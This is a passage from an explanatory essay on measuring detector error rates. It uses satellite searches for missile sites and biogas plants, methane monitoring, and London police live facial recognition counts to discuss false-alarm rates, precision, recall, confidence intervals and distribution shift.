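Cannaday and colleagues begin by warning that a detector with 99 percent accuracy would make 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres. They assume windows 64 metres wide that move in steps of 32 metres. One unbroken grid would hold 9.8 million windows, so a 1 percent error rate would produce about 97,700 errors. Their figure is correct if the windows stay inside separate tiles 640 metres wide. Each tile then holds 19 × 19 = 361 windows, which gives 8.8 million windows and 88,000 errors across the whole area.

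The step size affects the estimate far more than the tiles do. With the same detector and the same land, an unbroken grid would give about 24,000 errors at 64-metre steps and about 391,000 at 16-metre steps. So the estimate is a fair warning about scale, but it does not predict how many candidates an analyst would have to check. It counts each misclassified window as a separate error, although clustering merges many overlapping ones, and it assumes a 1 percent error rate on all kinds of land. The team's own detector, which was admittedly more than 99 percent accurate, left 38 false candidates per 10,000 square kilometres after clustering.

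### Forty-two minutes instead of sixty hours

Marcum and colleagues measured the 2017 detector's usefulness directly and found it considerable, despite a precision of 0.7 percent. Three students with several hundred hours of experience reading satellite images searched the study area by eye, taking an average of 60 hours each. Four people with no such experience reviewed the detector's candidates instead. A screen showed each candidate within its tile, with a closer view alongside, and the reviewer pressed a key to accept or reject it.

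The novices took an average of 42 minutes to review about 2,100 candidates, or 1.2 seconds each. Adjusted for the land the detector had skipped, this was 81 times faster than the unaided search. The novices found 86 percent of the sites, and 95 percent of the places they accepted were real, nearly the same as the 85 and 95 percent for the students who searched by eye. Two more experienced reviewers found every site they were shown and accepted nothing false.

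The novices spent about three minutes per site found, while the unaided students spent more than four hours. The false alarms took little time to review because a person can reject most pictures of a hillside or a factory at a glance. At the same rate, a region a hundred times as large would produce about 208,000 candidates, which would take 70 hours to review, compared with thousands of hours for an unaided search.

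The 81-fold gain covers only the time people spent looking. It leaves out collecting the training pictures, about 23 hours of computing to prepare and train the network, and about 13 hours to run it over the region. A team that uses the detector repeatedly would spread the training time over many searches. The detector also limited its users, who could not find the site that the clustering program had discarded.

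### When nobody has a complete list of targets

Unlike most searches, the missile-site studies had evidence that their list of targets was complete. Several people had examined the whole region independently of the detector, and the aided reviewers found no sites beyond the same 16. When the list is incomplete, some detections counted as false alarms are real targets missing from it.

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection*, searched parts of France for biogas plants, which make methane from manure and crop waste. Like the Missouri team, they checked each candidate for its parts, in this case tanks and piles of feedstock. In the department of Marne, which they had kept out of the training data, the detector raised 36 alarms. Only 18 matched a plant in the database, which would mean a precision of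 50 percent. On inspection another 10 proved to be real plants that the database lacked, so the true figure was 78 percent. Recall is harder to correct. The detector found 18 of the 21 listed plants, but nobody knows how many unlisted ones it missed.

The detector had looked better in its validation test, where it could find 95 percent of the plants with no false alarms on 40 pictures with a plant and 400 without. Over the whole Grand Est region, which includes Marne, 60 of its 311 alarms were false. This could happen even if the detector performed no worse on empty land. It processed more than 36,000 images of the region, so it raised about one false alarm per 600 images, and at that rate a test with 400 empty pictures would usually show one false alarm or none. Grand Est covers roughly 57,000 square kilometres, so there was about one false alarm per 1,000 square kilometres.

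de Senneville and colleagues also expected trouble from objects that the test did not contain, and they found that oil tanks, farms and industrial buildings could pass for biogas plants. They twice collected the detector's 100 most confident mistakes and added them to the training data as examples of what to ignore. On a harder validation set that included such mistakes, the precision-recall area for whole plants rose from 0.52 to 0.76.

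A worldwide search for methane leaks also lacked ground truth, on a much larger scale. In *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning*, Batchu, Conserva and colleagues (2026) analysed data from EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station that can detect methane from the light the gas absorbs. No one has a set of scenes known to be free of methane plumes, so they ran the detector on 20,000 scenes in which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory expected very few. The detector reported 1,513 plumes. A separate check of the light spectrum suggested that 355 were genuine, which left 1,158 unconfirmed.

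The paper reports about 0.07 unconfirmed plumes per scene, although 1,158 divided by 20,000 is 0.058. The lower figure equals about 4 per million square kilometres at the paper's stated scene size of 120 by 120 kilometres. Batchu and colleagues treat the unconfirmed plumes as an upper limit on the false alarms in these scenes, because some may be real leaks too weak to confirm. Most of them lay over hills or dense forest, so the rate should be higher in a search confined to such land.

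Even at that low rate, the spectral check supported only 23 percent of the detections in the quiet scenes. In 1,084 other scenes, where analysts had marked 1,689 plumes, 67 percent of the detections matched a marked plume. The two checks differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the difference is in the direction the density formula predicts.

False alarms are easier to count in scenes known to contain no targets, because every alarm there is false. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) used scenes without people to test detectors that look for whatever a written query names. One of them, GLIP, reported about 21 people per image at a threshold of 0.25, and at least one in every image. The paper warns that detectors with similar overall accuracy can give a rescue team very different numbers of false alarms. Some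 of the false alarms fell on belongings, which a rescue team might want to know about, though they are rightly counted as errors.

For a large region, establishing the truth can take more work than running the detector. *Definitions and Performance Measures* says that verifying a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 square kilometres would require knowing the truth about an area nearly the size of Connecticut, and it calls this infeasible. The Missouri team managed about six times that area, which took some 180 hours of searching by eye, but they were looking for stationary targets up to 250 metres across.

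## What "false-alarm rate" can mean

For a camera in a shopping street, people use "false-alarm rate" to mean false alarms per person scanned, false alarms per hour, or the share of alarms that are false. These numbers are very different, even when they describe the same false alarms. A search over land has no natural units to count, so it needs a rate per square kilometre.

British police forces publish counts from their use of live face recognition, which are useful for comparing these rates. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment, describes how the system works. Cameras film people in a public place, and software turns each face into a set of numbers. The software compares these with the faces on a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score passes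 the threshold, the system alerts officers, who look at the two pictures and decide whether to act. A target here is a passer-by who is on the watchlist.

### One false alert, five rates

On 3 August 2026, London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran the system on Cricklewood Broadway for 3 hours and 22 minutes. The Met's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists about 3,500 faces and six alerts, five correct and one false.

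| False alerts per | Cricklewood | Question | Who tends to quote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| non-target | 1 in about 3,495 (0.029%) | How often does the system flag someone who is not on the list? | developers and test laboratories |
| person scanned | 1 in 3,500 (0.029%) | What is a passer-by's chance of a false alert? | police forces |
| alert | 1 in 6 (17%) | How likely is this alert to be wrong? | officers on the spot, and critics |
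| hour | 1 in 3.4 hours | How much work will false alerts cause? | whoever plans the staffing |

"False-alarm rate" can mean three things. The first is the false-positive rate, the share of non-targets that trigger an alarm. The second is the share of all items that trigger a false alarm. These two are nearly equal when targets are rare, as when almost nobody in the street is on a watchlist, but they differ when targets are common. If half of all items are targets, a false-positive rate of 1 percent means that only 0.5 percent of all items trigger a false alarm. The third is the share of alarms that are false, which equals one minus precision and which statisticians call the false discovery rate.

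The Met's records have a column headed "False Alert Rate", which shows 0.028 percent for Cricklewood. That figure is correct as a rate per face, but a reader who takes it for the chance that an alert is wrong will be off by a factor of almost 600.

A supplier could quote an even smaller rate, about 1 in 63 million. The watchlist that day had 18,045 entries, so the software made about 63 million comparisons between a face and an entry, and one of them produced a false alert. This rate is useful for comparing algorithms tested on lists of different lengths, but it was of little use to anyone in Cricklewood.

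### The same rate per face, with and without correct alerts

In its annual report for September 2024 to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police counted 3,147,436 faces, 2,077 alerts and 10 false alerts. Its announcement of the report, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), gives the false alert rate as 0.0003 percent, which is the rate per face. The rate per alert is 0.48 percent, which is also low in this case.

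British Transport Police, which polices the railways, began a facial recognition pilot at London stations in February 2026. By June it had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch is a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology, but *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) also reports a single false match.

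| Deployment | Faces | Correct alerts | False alerts | False per face | False per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, Oxford Circus, 2020 | 8,600 | 1 | 7 | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| Met, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,067 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| Met, January to 16 October 2026 | about 4.6 million | about 2,860 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

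The rail pilot and the Met's annual report have the same false-alert rate per face, but almost every Met alert was correct and the only rail alert was wrong. One alert is far too few to establish that rail alerts are usually wrong. The lack of correct rail alerts is better evidence that something differed between the two, because at the Met's rate of one correct alert per 1,523 faces, the rail cameras would have produced about 217 correct alerts.

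A pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, is an even closer comparison. Statewatch's *England* reports that the Met scanned almost half a million faces there with one false alert, and that the force had not released its full evaluation. Officers made 173 arrests during the pilot, or one every 35 minutes, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The rail pilot had scanned more than 500,000 faces by the end of September, at a cost of £320,000. Liang reports one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. The two pilots' false-alert rates are practically identical, so they don't reflect the large difference in arrests and can't help anyone choose between the systems.

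The Croydon figures also use different denominators, with arrests counted per minute and false alerts per face. The arrest figures imply about 100 hours of operation. Measured by time, Croydon therefore had one arrest every 35 minutes and one false alert in about 100 hours, which is still a very good result.

A false-alert rate of zero can tell us even less. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a government data release, lists a three-day operation at the port of Holyhead with 2,038 faces, a watchlist of 1,942 and no alerts of any kind. The operation's incorrect alert rate is 0, but a camera that wasn't working would have scored the same, just as a detector that never raises an alarm has high accuracy when targets are rare.

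### Threshold, watchlist and place

The Met's record has improved enormously since 2020. South West Londoner, using deployment records, puts the false share of alerts at 87.5 percent in 2020, which matches the seven in eight at Oxford Circus, and at 0.56 percent in 2025. Between Oxford Circus and the 2024–25 report, false alerts per face fell about 256-fold, while correct alerts per face rose between five and six times. Most of the gain in precision therefore came from fewer false alerts. (The second factor is rough, since it rests on a single correct alert in 2020.)

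One reason is the software. Holgate and Farbey record that the Met began full operation in January 2020 using the NEC-3 algorithm. The force later commissioned tests of a newer algorithm, NeoFace M40, which British Transport Police also use.

Another factor is the threshold. Every deployment in the Met's 2026 records has a threshold of 0.64. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives 0.6 as the minimum and 0.64 as typical. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which writes briefings for Parliament, gives 0.6 for the 2,077 alerts of 2024–25. A higher threshold removes chance resemblances, but the published counts include no comparison at a lower setting, so readers can't use them to separate the threshold's effect from that of the better algorithm.

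The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested NeoFace M40 for the Met and South Wales Police and reported in 2023. At the settings police use, it found an 89 percent chance of identifying someone on the watchlist. With 10,000 images on the list, the chance of a false alert was at worst 1 in 6,000 per person. At that rate, the Met would have had about 525 false alerts in its reporting year, but it had 10. The higher threshold may explain part of the gap. The Met describes its face counts as estimates, and one person who passes twice may count as two faces, which would lower the rate per face.

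The length of the watchlist matters because the software compares every passer-by with every entry. Suppose a single comparison has a small chance p of a false match. If comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match against a list of N people is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ N × p

so doubling the list roughly doubles a passer-by's risk. NPL's 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 images would become about 1 in 3,300 with 18,000. In 2026 the Met's lists ranged from about 14,900 to 18,800 entries. Correct alerts do not necessarily keep pace. They rise only if the added people are likely to walk past the camera, so a list padded with people who live elsewhere adds false alerts and hardly any correct ones.

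The Met's policy raises the base rate, and therefore the precision, by matching the list to the place. Most deployments are in "crime hotspots", which Holgate and Farbey describe as areas 300 to 500 metres across that rank in the top quarter of their police district for crime or growth in crime. The list for a hotspot includes people the local command seeks for offences common there, as well as suspects in serious crimes and people wanted by the courts.

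Even within London the base rate varies widely. On 12 May 2026 the cameras on Tottenham Court Road scanned 32,041 faces and raised five alerts. The next day in Lewisham they scanned 7,158 faces and raised 15. The threshold was the same, the two watchlists differed by 15 entries, and the force recorded all 20 alerts as correct. The number of alerts per face scanned was 13 times as high in Lewisham. With a false-alert rate of 1 in 6,000, NPL's worst case, precision would have been about 93 percent in Lewisham and 48 percent on Tottenham Court Road. The Met's precision changes little between such places only because its false-alert rate is now so low.

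The rail pilot used the same algorithm as NPL's tests, so the algorithm alone is unlikely to explain the pilot's lack of correct alerts. British Transport Police describe the railway's population as transient, and a plausible guess is that this made it hard to list people likely to pass a given camera. Poor camera positions or a short list could also explain the result. The force has since taken the trial to the Underground to see how the system performs in a different setting, and has extended it until November, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026).

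### People who walked past unnoticed

None of these rates counts misses. When someone on the watchlist passes and the system raises no alert, the software deletes the biometric data at once and nobody learns of the error. The Met can therefore report its precision but not its recall. For the same reason, the rail result could mean either that nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras or that the system missed everyone who did.

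A controlled test can measure both false alarms and misses because the testers know whose faces are on the list. If NPL's 89 percent recall held in the street, the Met's 2,067 correct alerts would imply about 255 misses. If recall were 50 percent, there would have been as many misses as correct alerts. Raising the threshold cannot increase recall, so if the 89 percent came from a threshold of 0.6, it is an upper limit for recall at 0.64 under the same conditions. Faces are also harder to recognise in the street than in a test. POST lists crowding, poor images and partly hidden faces among the causes of error, and cites a finding that the error rate rises by up to 9.3 percent outside a test environment, but doesn't specify which error.

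Police could estimate recall in the field by adding volunteers to the list, sending them past the cameras at ordinary times and counting how many the system detects. The estimate would be too high if the volunteers looked ahead and walked at a steady pace, since a person avoiding arrest may wear a hood or turn away.

In the 2026 records, the Met classes about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of them were wrong, the false share of alerts would roughly quadruple, from 0.6 to 2.3 percent, but nearly all alerts would still be correct.

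### Error rates by group

An overall rate can hide differences between groups. NPL found no statistically significant differences by age, gender or ethnicity at the settings police use for live recognition. POST summarises this as no difference in performance between groups, which is a stronger claim. A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because it recorded too few errors to reveal one, and false alerts are scarce at a strict threshold. British Transport Police say NPL recommended a setting to minimise both false alerts and unequal treatment.

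Police also use retrospective search, in which they compare a picture from a past incident with stored images. POST reports that later tests of a widely used algorithm for this purpose, in 2025, did find more false positives for Black and Asian faces. With the threshold set at 0.8, it says, Black women had the highest percentage of wrong identifications, 9.9 percent.

The 9.9 percent figure probably means that 9.9 percent of the searches for Black women who were not in the database returned someone else. Taken literally, it would mean that Black women accounted for 9.9 percent of all the false identifications, but if the largest share were 9.9 percent, there would have to be at least eleven groups for the shares to add up to 100. The two readings differ only in the denominator, but the probable one would be a serious disparity and the literal one a minor disparity. Neither figure applies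 to live recognition, which uses different software, and a score of 0.8 in one algorithm need not be stricter than 0.64 in another. National Physical Laboratory (2026) describes a separate evaluation of a third system, Corsight's Apollo 4, for both accuracy and differences between groups.

The street evidence on the Met's live system consists of ten false alerts, eight of which concerned Black people. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force called this a very small sample and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on how many of the ten alerts we should have expected to concern Black people.

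Suppose the system treats everyone alike and each false alert is a separate draw from the people at risk of one. If 30 percent of those people are Black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people about once in 630 such sets. The figure is about once in 80 at 40 percent and once in 18 at 50 percent. By the usual standard of 1 in 20, the imbalance is significant unless Black people made up about half or more of those at risk. Ten cases is a small sample, but it is enough to cast strong doubt on equal treatment if the share was 30 percent.

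The ten errors can't show why. Black people may have made up a large part of the crowds at the chosen places, the watchlists, or both. A false match usually pairs two people who look alike, so a watchlist with many Black faces makes false matches more likely for Black passers-by, even if the algorithm has the same low error rate per comparison for every group. Or the algorithm may make more errors on Black faces. Distinguishing these explanations would require the ethnic make-up of both the crowds and the watchlists, and many more than ten errors.

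The risk of a false alert can also be small even when the disparity between groups is large. If 30 percent of the faces were Black, the rate of false alerts per face was about 1 in 118,000 for Black people, which was about nine times the rate for everyone else.

### What the police and their critics disagree about

The Met defends face recognition by pointing to its results. The technology led to 962 arrests in the reporting year, over a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. Nobody was arrested because of a false alert. Of the ten people falsely flagged, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, later cited 12 false alerts from more than three million faces "last year", presumably calendar year 2025.

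Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. That can be true even if 99.5 percent of alerts were correct, because an alert is correct whenever the system recognises someone on the list. The list also includes people under court orders, whom officers may stop to check that they are complying. One of them, a registered sex offender in Lewisham, was jailed after a check found that he had been hiding his browsing history. If only people to be arrested count as targets, precision was about 46 percent, with 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts. Both figures are right for their own definition of a target, but an alert that leads to a useful check without an arrest is hardly a false alarm.

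The Met has the stronger statistical argument about how often an alert identifies the right person. But it has no comparable evidence about how many people it misses, and its explanation for the eight-in-ten figure is incomplete.

The dispute over privacy would remain even if the system never made an error. Big Brother Watch's main complaint is that police scanned more than three million people in a year, nearly all of them of no interest to the police, without a law written for the purpose. The relevant number for that complaint is how many people were scanned, which a lower false-alert rate does not change. In an earlier case against South Wales Police, however, the Court of Appeal held that the effect on a passer-by whom the police did not stop was negligible, and that the number of people affected did not give it more weight.

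The 2026 case began with a false alert. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. South West Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes. The alert also shows a limit of the formula for watchlists, because a man whose brother is on the list is much more likely to be falsely matched than the average passer-by.

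Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy the Met adopted in September 2024. They argued that it left officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. On 21 April 2026 the court dismissed the claim, finding the rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) stresses that the judges were not assessing the merits of face recognition as a policing tool. They declined to admit expert reports on its reach or effectiveness. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the police's equality duty, and the judges were not persuaded on the evidence before them that concerns about discrimination made it unlawful. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

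Rowley said the judgment showed that fairness and accuracy had been part of the design from the beginning. The court found safeguards in the policy, but it made no finding on how often the system is wrong, or about whom. It also did not decide whether the arrests justify scanning millions of people. Ministers may still have to decide that, since the government's consultation on a new legal framework for face recognition closed in February 2026.

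## How much testing a claimed error rate needs

The Met's false-alert rate is based on ten errors, and the perfect recall in the missile-site search on 16 sites. Rarity makes both false alarms and misses hard to measure. A tester may have only a few dozen targets to measure recall on. Non-targets are plentiful, but a useful detector of rare targets makes so few false alarms that a tester may have to run millions of items to see one.

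*How many to sample?*, a set of guidelines for monitoring animal welfare, shows that rarer problems require larger samples. If 5 percent of animals have a problem, an inspector needs to sample 5,711 animals to expect an upper limit no more than a tenth above the true rate, at 95 percent confidence. If 1 percent have it, the same relative precision requires 29,799 animals.

### When a test produces no false alarms

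Suppose a detector raises no false alarm in n independent trials, meaning that the outcome of one trial tells us nothing about the others. If its true false-positive rate is p, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate we cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence is the one at which a clean test would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so:

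p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a test of 300 items without an error supports a claim that the error rate is below 1 percent, but no stronger claim. Supporting a claimed rate of one in a million takes about three million error-free trials.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and note that it can be adapted to other confidence levels. The 3 becomes 2.3 at 90 percent confidence and 4.6 at 99 percent. Their example is a cancer drug that damages the hearing of up to 31 percent of patients. If seven patients take an added protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90 percent confident that the rate is below 31 percent. This result may justify a larger trial, but Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless on such evidence.

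Supporting a claimed false alarm rate of one in a million takes at least three million trials with no false alarms. If there is one false alarm, it takes 4.7 million trials, and if there are ten, 17 million. A detector that only just meets the claim will usually fail the three-million-trial test. Even a detector with a true rate of one in two million has only a 22 percent chance of completing it without a false alarm. To pass nine times in ten, a detector needs a true rate of about one in 28 million.

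A test with no false matches doesn't show that the false-positive rate is zero. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports a test of the Met's software at the National Physical Laboratory. No volunteer triggered a false match in the live-camera test at a threshold of 0.64 or higher, and Mansfield concludes that the false-positive rate there is "identically 0.0" for all groups. But about 400 volunteers made about 4,000 passes, so by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,300 passes against the test's watchlist of 178,000 images. For a list of 18,000, the limit would be about 1 in 13,000. Mansfield also records a score of 0.653, above the threshold, between two different people in a search of still photographs. The Met's cameras, which run at 0.64, produced 17 false alerts between January and mid-October 2026, so the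 rate is very low but not zero.

### Intervals for the missile sites and the false alerts

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The exact version excludes a rate if, at that rate, a result at least as high as the observed one would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time, or if a result at least as low would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time.

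| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missile sites found: 16 of 16 | 100% | 79% to 100% |
| False alarms in the missile-site cross-validation: 1 in 404 | 0.25% | 0.006% to 1.4% |
| Met false alerts: 10 in 3,147,436 faces | 3.2 per million | 1.5 to 5.8 per million |

For the missile sites, the lower limit on recall is 79.4 percent, the solution to recall^16 = 0.025. A detector with a recall of 80 percent would still find every site in about one of every 36 tests of 16 sites. By the same method, the team would have needed to test 72 sites without a miss to support a recall of 95 percent, and 368 to support 99 percent. Cannaday and colleagues had 117 sites in all and used 101 of them for training.

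The interval for the Metropolitan Police runs from about half the observed rate to nearly twice that rate. It is this wide because there were only ten errors, even with three million faces. With 100 errors, it would run from about 0.8 to 1.2 times the observed rate. The 2026 figure of 17 in about 4.6 million, or 3.7 per million, falls well inside the earlier interval.

The interval in the middle row corresponds to between about 1,200 and 270,000 false detections across 19.7 million windows. The published count of 2,079 detections falls inside that range, so chance alone could explain why the search went better than the missile-site test predicted, although the choice of test pictures probably contributed.

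The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n), fails badly here. At 16 out of 16 its width is zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked this interval on simulated tests of language models with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval, and they consider the exact interval somewhat too wide. For the missile sites, the lower limit is 81 percent by Wilson's method and 80 percent by the Bayesian method with a uniform prior, so the choice among these three intervals matters little.

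A perfect score needs a confidence interval only when it is used to make a claim about other cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The detector's recall on those 16 sites was 100 percent, and that statement needs no interval, but its recall on other sites like them could be 79 percent. NIST uses data from 22 language models to show that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A separate NIST draft on benchmark testing recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according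 to ExecutiveGov. Both documents concern language models, but the distinction applies equally to detectors.

### Repeated sightings and near-duplicate images

The calculations so far assume independent trials, which few tests have. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers, most of whom had walked past the cameras ten times, making 3,988 passes in total. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the software raised seven false alerts, all from three people. The group averages imply that one woman accounted for five of them. Similarly, Mansfield had earlier found that the Met's software matched one volunteer's photographs to five different strangers with scores above 0.6, for no reason he could identify.

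If some people are prone to false matches, a second pass by the same person adds less information than a pass by somebody new. When each person makes m passes and the outcomes for one person have a correlation r, the test is worth roughly this many independent passes:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The laboratory averaged the results by person and reported a false-positive rate of 0.17 percent, with a standard error of 0.13 points. The standard error for 3,988 independent passes would be about half that. The test was therefore only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent passes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between passes by the same person. Even with the corrected standard error, the interval is poor, because 0.17 plus or minus 0.25 extends below zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that adjusting the textbook formula for such clusters doesn't make it reliable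 in small tests.

The laboratory got more false alerts to count from the same passes by using a watchlist of 180,000 images, about ten times as long as the Met's lists, and then divided the resulting rate by ten. However, the longer watchlist did not add any new faces in front of the camera.

In image collections the repeats are harder to notice. Radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, as Shaya (2026) notes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*. If a tester splits the images at random, near-copies of the training images end up in the test, and a network can score well by memorizing the training images. One benchmark in the study has a published total of 194,324 images, but this counts every image twice, in two coordinate systems. Without the double counting, there are about 97,000 images of 40 vehicle models, and the benchmark's standard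 split is random. It is safer to keep all the images of one object or site on the same side of the split, although the test then has far fewer independent items than images.

### Choosing the detector on the test data

A tester can guarantee zero false positives in a test by setting the threshold just above the highest-scoring non-target. If the test included n non-targets, the next one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of outscoring them all, so the expected false-positive rate is about 1/n even though the measured rate is zero.

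A test with no false positives is weaker evidence when the detector was picked as the best of many. Suppose 20 detectors all have a false-positive rate of 3/n, so each has a 5 percent chance of producing no false positives on n target-free examples. If their errors are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one produces none, and a developer who reports only that one will appear to have shown a rate below 3/n. Cannaday and colleagues compared ten newer networks on the same 101 missile sites and chose the one with the best scores. It found one more site than the runner-up, a difference that could easily be luck. Their search of a separate region was a fair test of that choice.

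The usual remedy is to keep the test data away from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme NIST began in July 2026 that scores models on data their makers cannot see. Hidden data is less useful if developers can submit many versions and keep the best-scoring one.

### Auditing the silences

Most detectors in ordinary use, like the Met's cameras, leave no record of the targets they miss. When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The same questions apply to a detector with no known misses. The direct way to answer them is to examine some of the items that raised no alarm.

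Suppose a detector searches a million image tiles and raises 2,000 alarms. Analysts check them all and confirm 80 targets. They then examine a random 3,000 of the 998,000 tiles without alarms and find no targets. By the rule of three, at most about 1 in 1,000 of the tiles without alarms contains a target. That still allows 998 missed targets, so recall could be as low as 80 / 1,078, or 7 percent. To show that recall is at least 80 percent, the analysts must rule out more than 20 misses, which means examining about 150,000 randomly chosen tiles without alarms and finding no targets. At about 3.3 seconds per tile, the pace of the students who searched for missile sites by eye, that would take nearly 140 hours.

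The analysts can do better by concentrating their checks on tiles that scored just below the alarm threshold. Suppose there are 8,000 such tiles, and the analysts divide the same 3,000 checks as follows.

| Silent tiles | Number | Checked | Targets found | Estimated misses | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 8,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 20 | 6 to 47 |
| Lower scores | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | up to 2,970 |

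They checked one in four of the high-scoring tiles, so each target they found there counts as four. This gives an estimate of 20 missed targets and a recall of 80 percent (80 of 100 targets). A plain random sample of 3,000 tiles would have had a 6 percent chance of including any of those 20 targets.

The weakness is in the second row. If all the misses scored just below the threshold, recall would be between about 63 and 93 percent. But 1,000 clean checks among 990,000 tiles still allow nearly 3,000 misses, and with that many, recall would be about 3 percent. Weighting the sample towards high scores is an efficient way to measure misses just below the threshold, but it tells us very little about targets that the detector scored as obviously harmless, which could well include an unfamiliar type.

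An audit's accuracy also depends on the auditors' skill. The students who searched by eye found 85 percent of the missile sites, so auditors of similar skill would overlook about one in seven of the targets the detector missed.

### Planting known targets

A tester can plant known targets instead of searching for the ones a detector missed. For the face-recognition tests, volunteers joined the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, and staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every pass. The police left the volunteers off the live watchlist to avoid disrupting the operation, and the laboratory later replayed the video against a list that included them. This gave 3,988 passes by people known to be on the list, far more than any force could collect by waiting for real suspects. Corsight's software recognised the volunteers on 89 percent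 of passes at a threshold of 55.

Planted targets tend to be easier to detect than real ones. These volunteers were told not to look down at their phones, and their watchlist photographs were well-lit portraits taken the same day, whereas a wanted person's picture may be years old. For satellite imagery, a tester would have to build a mock-up of the target or insert a picture of it into the image, and the measured recall would depend partly on how good the imitation was.

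Recall also varied by day, from 84 percent at one Oxford Street deployment to 93 percent at Piccadilly Circus. The difference was statistically significant, even though all five days were bright and sunny. The mix of volunteers also varied, so location may not fully explain the difference. An interval around the overall recall of 89 percent accounts for chance differences among similar volunteers on similar days, but not for the effects of a dark evening or a different camera.

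## When the scene, sensor or weather changes

A test measures recall and the false-positive rate under particular conditions, such as the five sunny days on which volunteers walked past the face-recognition cameras. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a developer used to build or test a detector and the data the detector processes in use. Some shifts change only precision, but when a shift changes recall or the false-positive rate, the figures from the test no longer apply.

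### Which error rates a shift changes

| What changes | Example | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | the same missile sites become ten times rarer | same | same |
| Appearance of known targets | tank crews turn the turret or fit fuel drums | usually falls | same |
| Types of target | a new model of launcher | usually falls | same |
| Background | a search moves from desert to a port | may change if the detector relies on the background | rises or falls |
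| The whole image | snow, haze, a new sensor or viewing angle | usually falls | rises or falls |

Bayes' rule can correct for a change in the base rate, but a change in the scene, sensor or weather requires new measurements of recall and the false-positive rate.

Operators are more likely to notice a rise in false alarms than a fall in recall. Suppose the cargo screener's false-positive rate doubles. Alarms rise from 590 to 1,090, precision drops from 15 to 8 percent, and the staff complain. If its recall halves instead, precision also drops to 8 percent, but alarms fall from 590 to 545. Staff at the conveyor belt cannot see that the number of threats reaching the aircraft has risen from 10 to 55.

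Haze that lowers every score is even worse, because it reduces correct alarms as well as false ones, and an operator who judged the detector only by its number of false alarms would think it had improved.

### Standard and extended operating conditions

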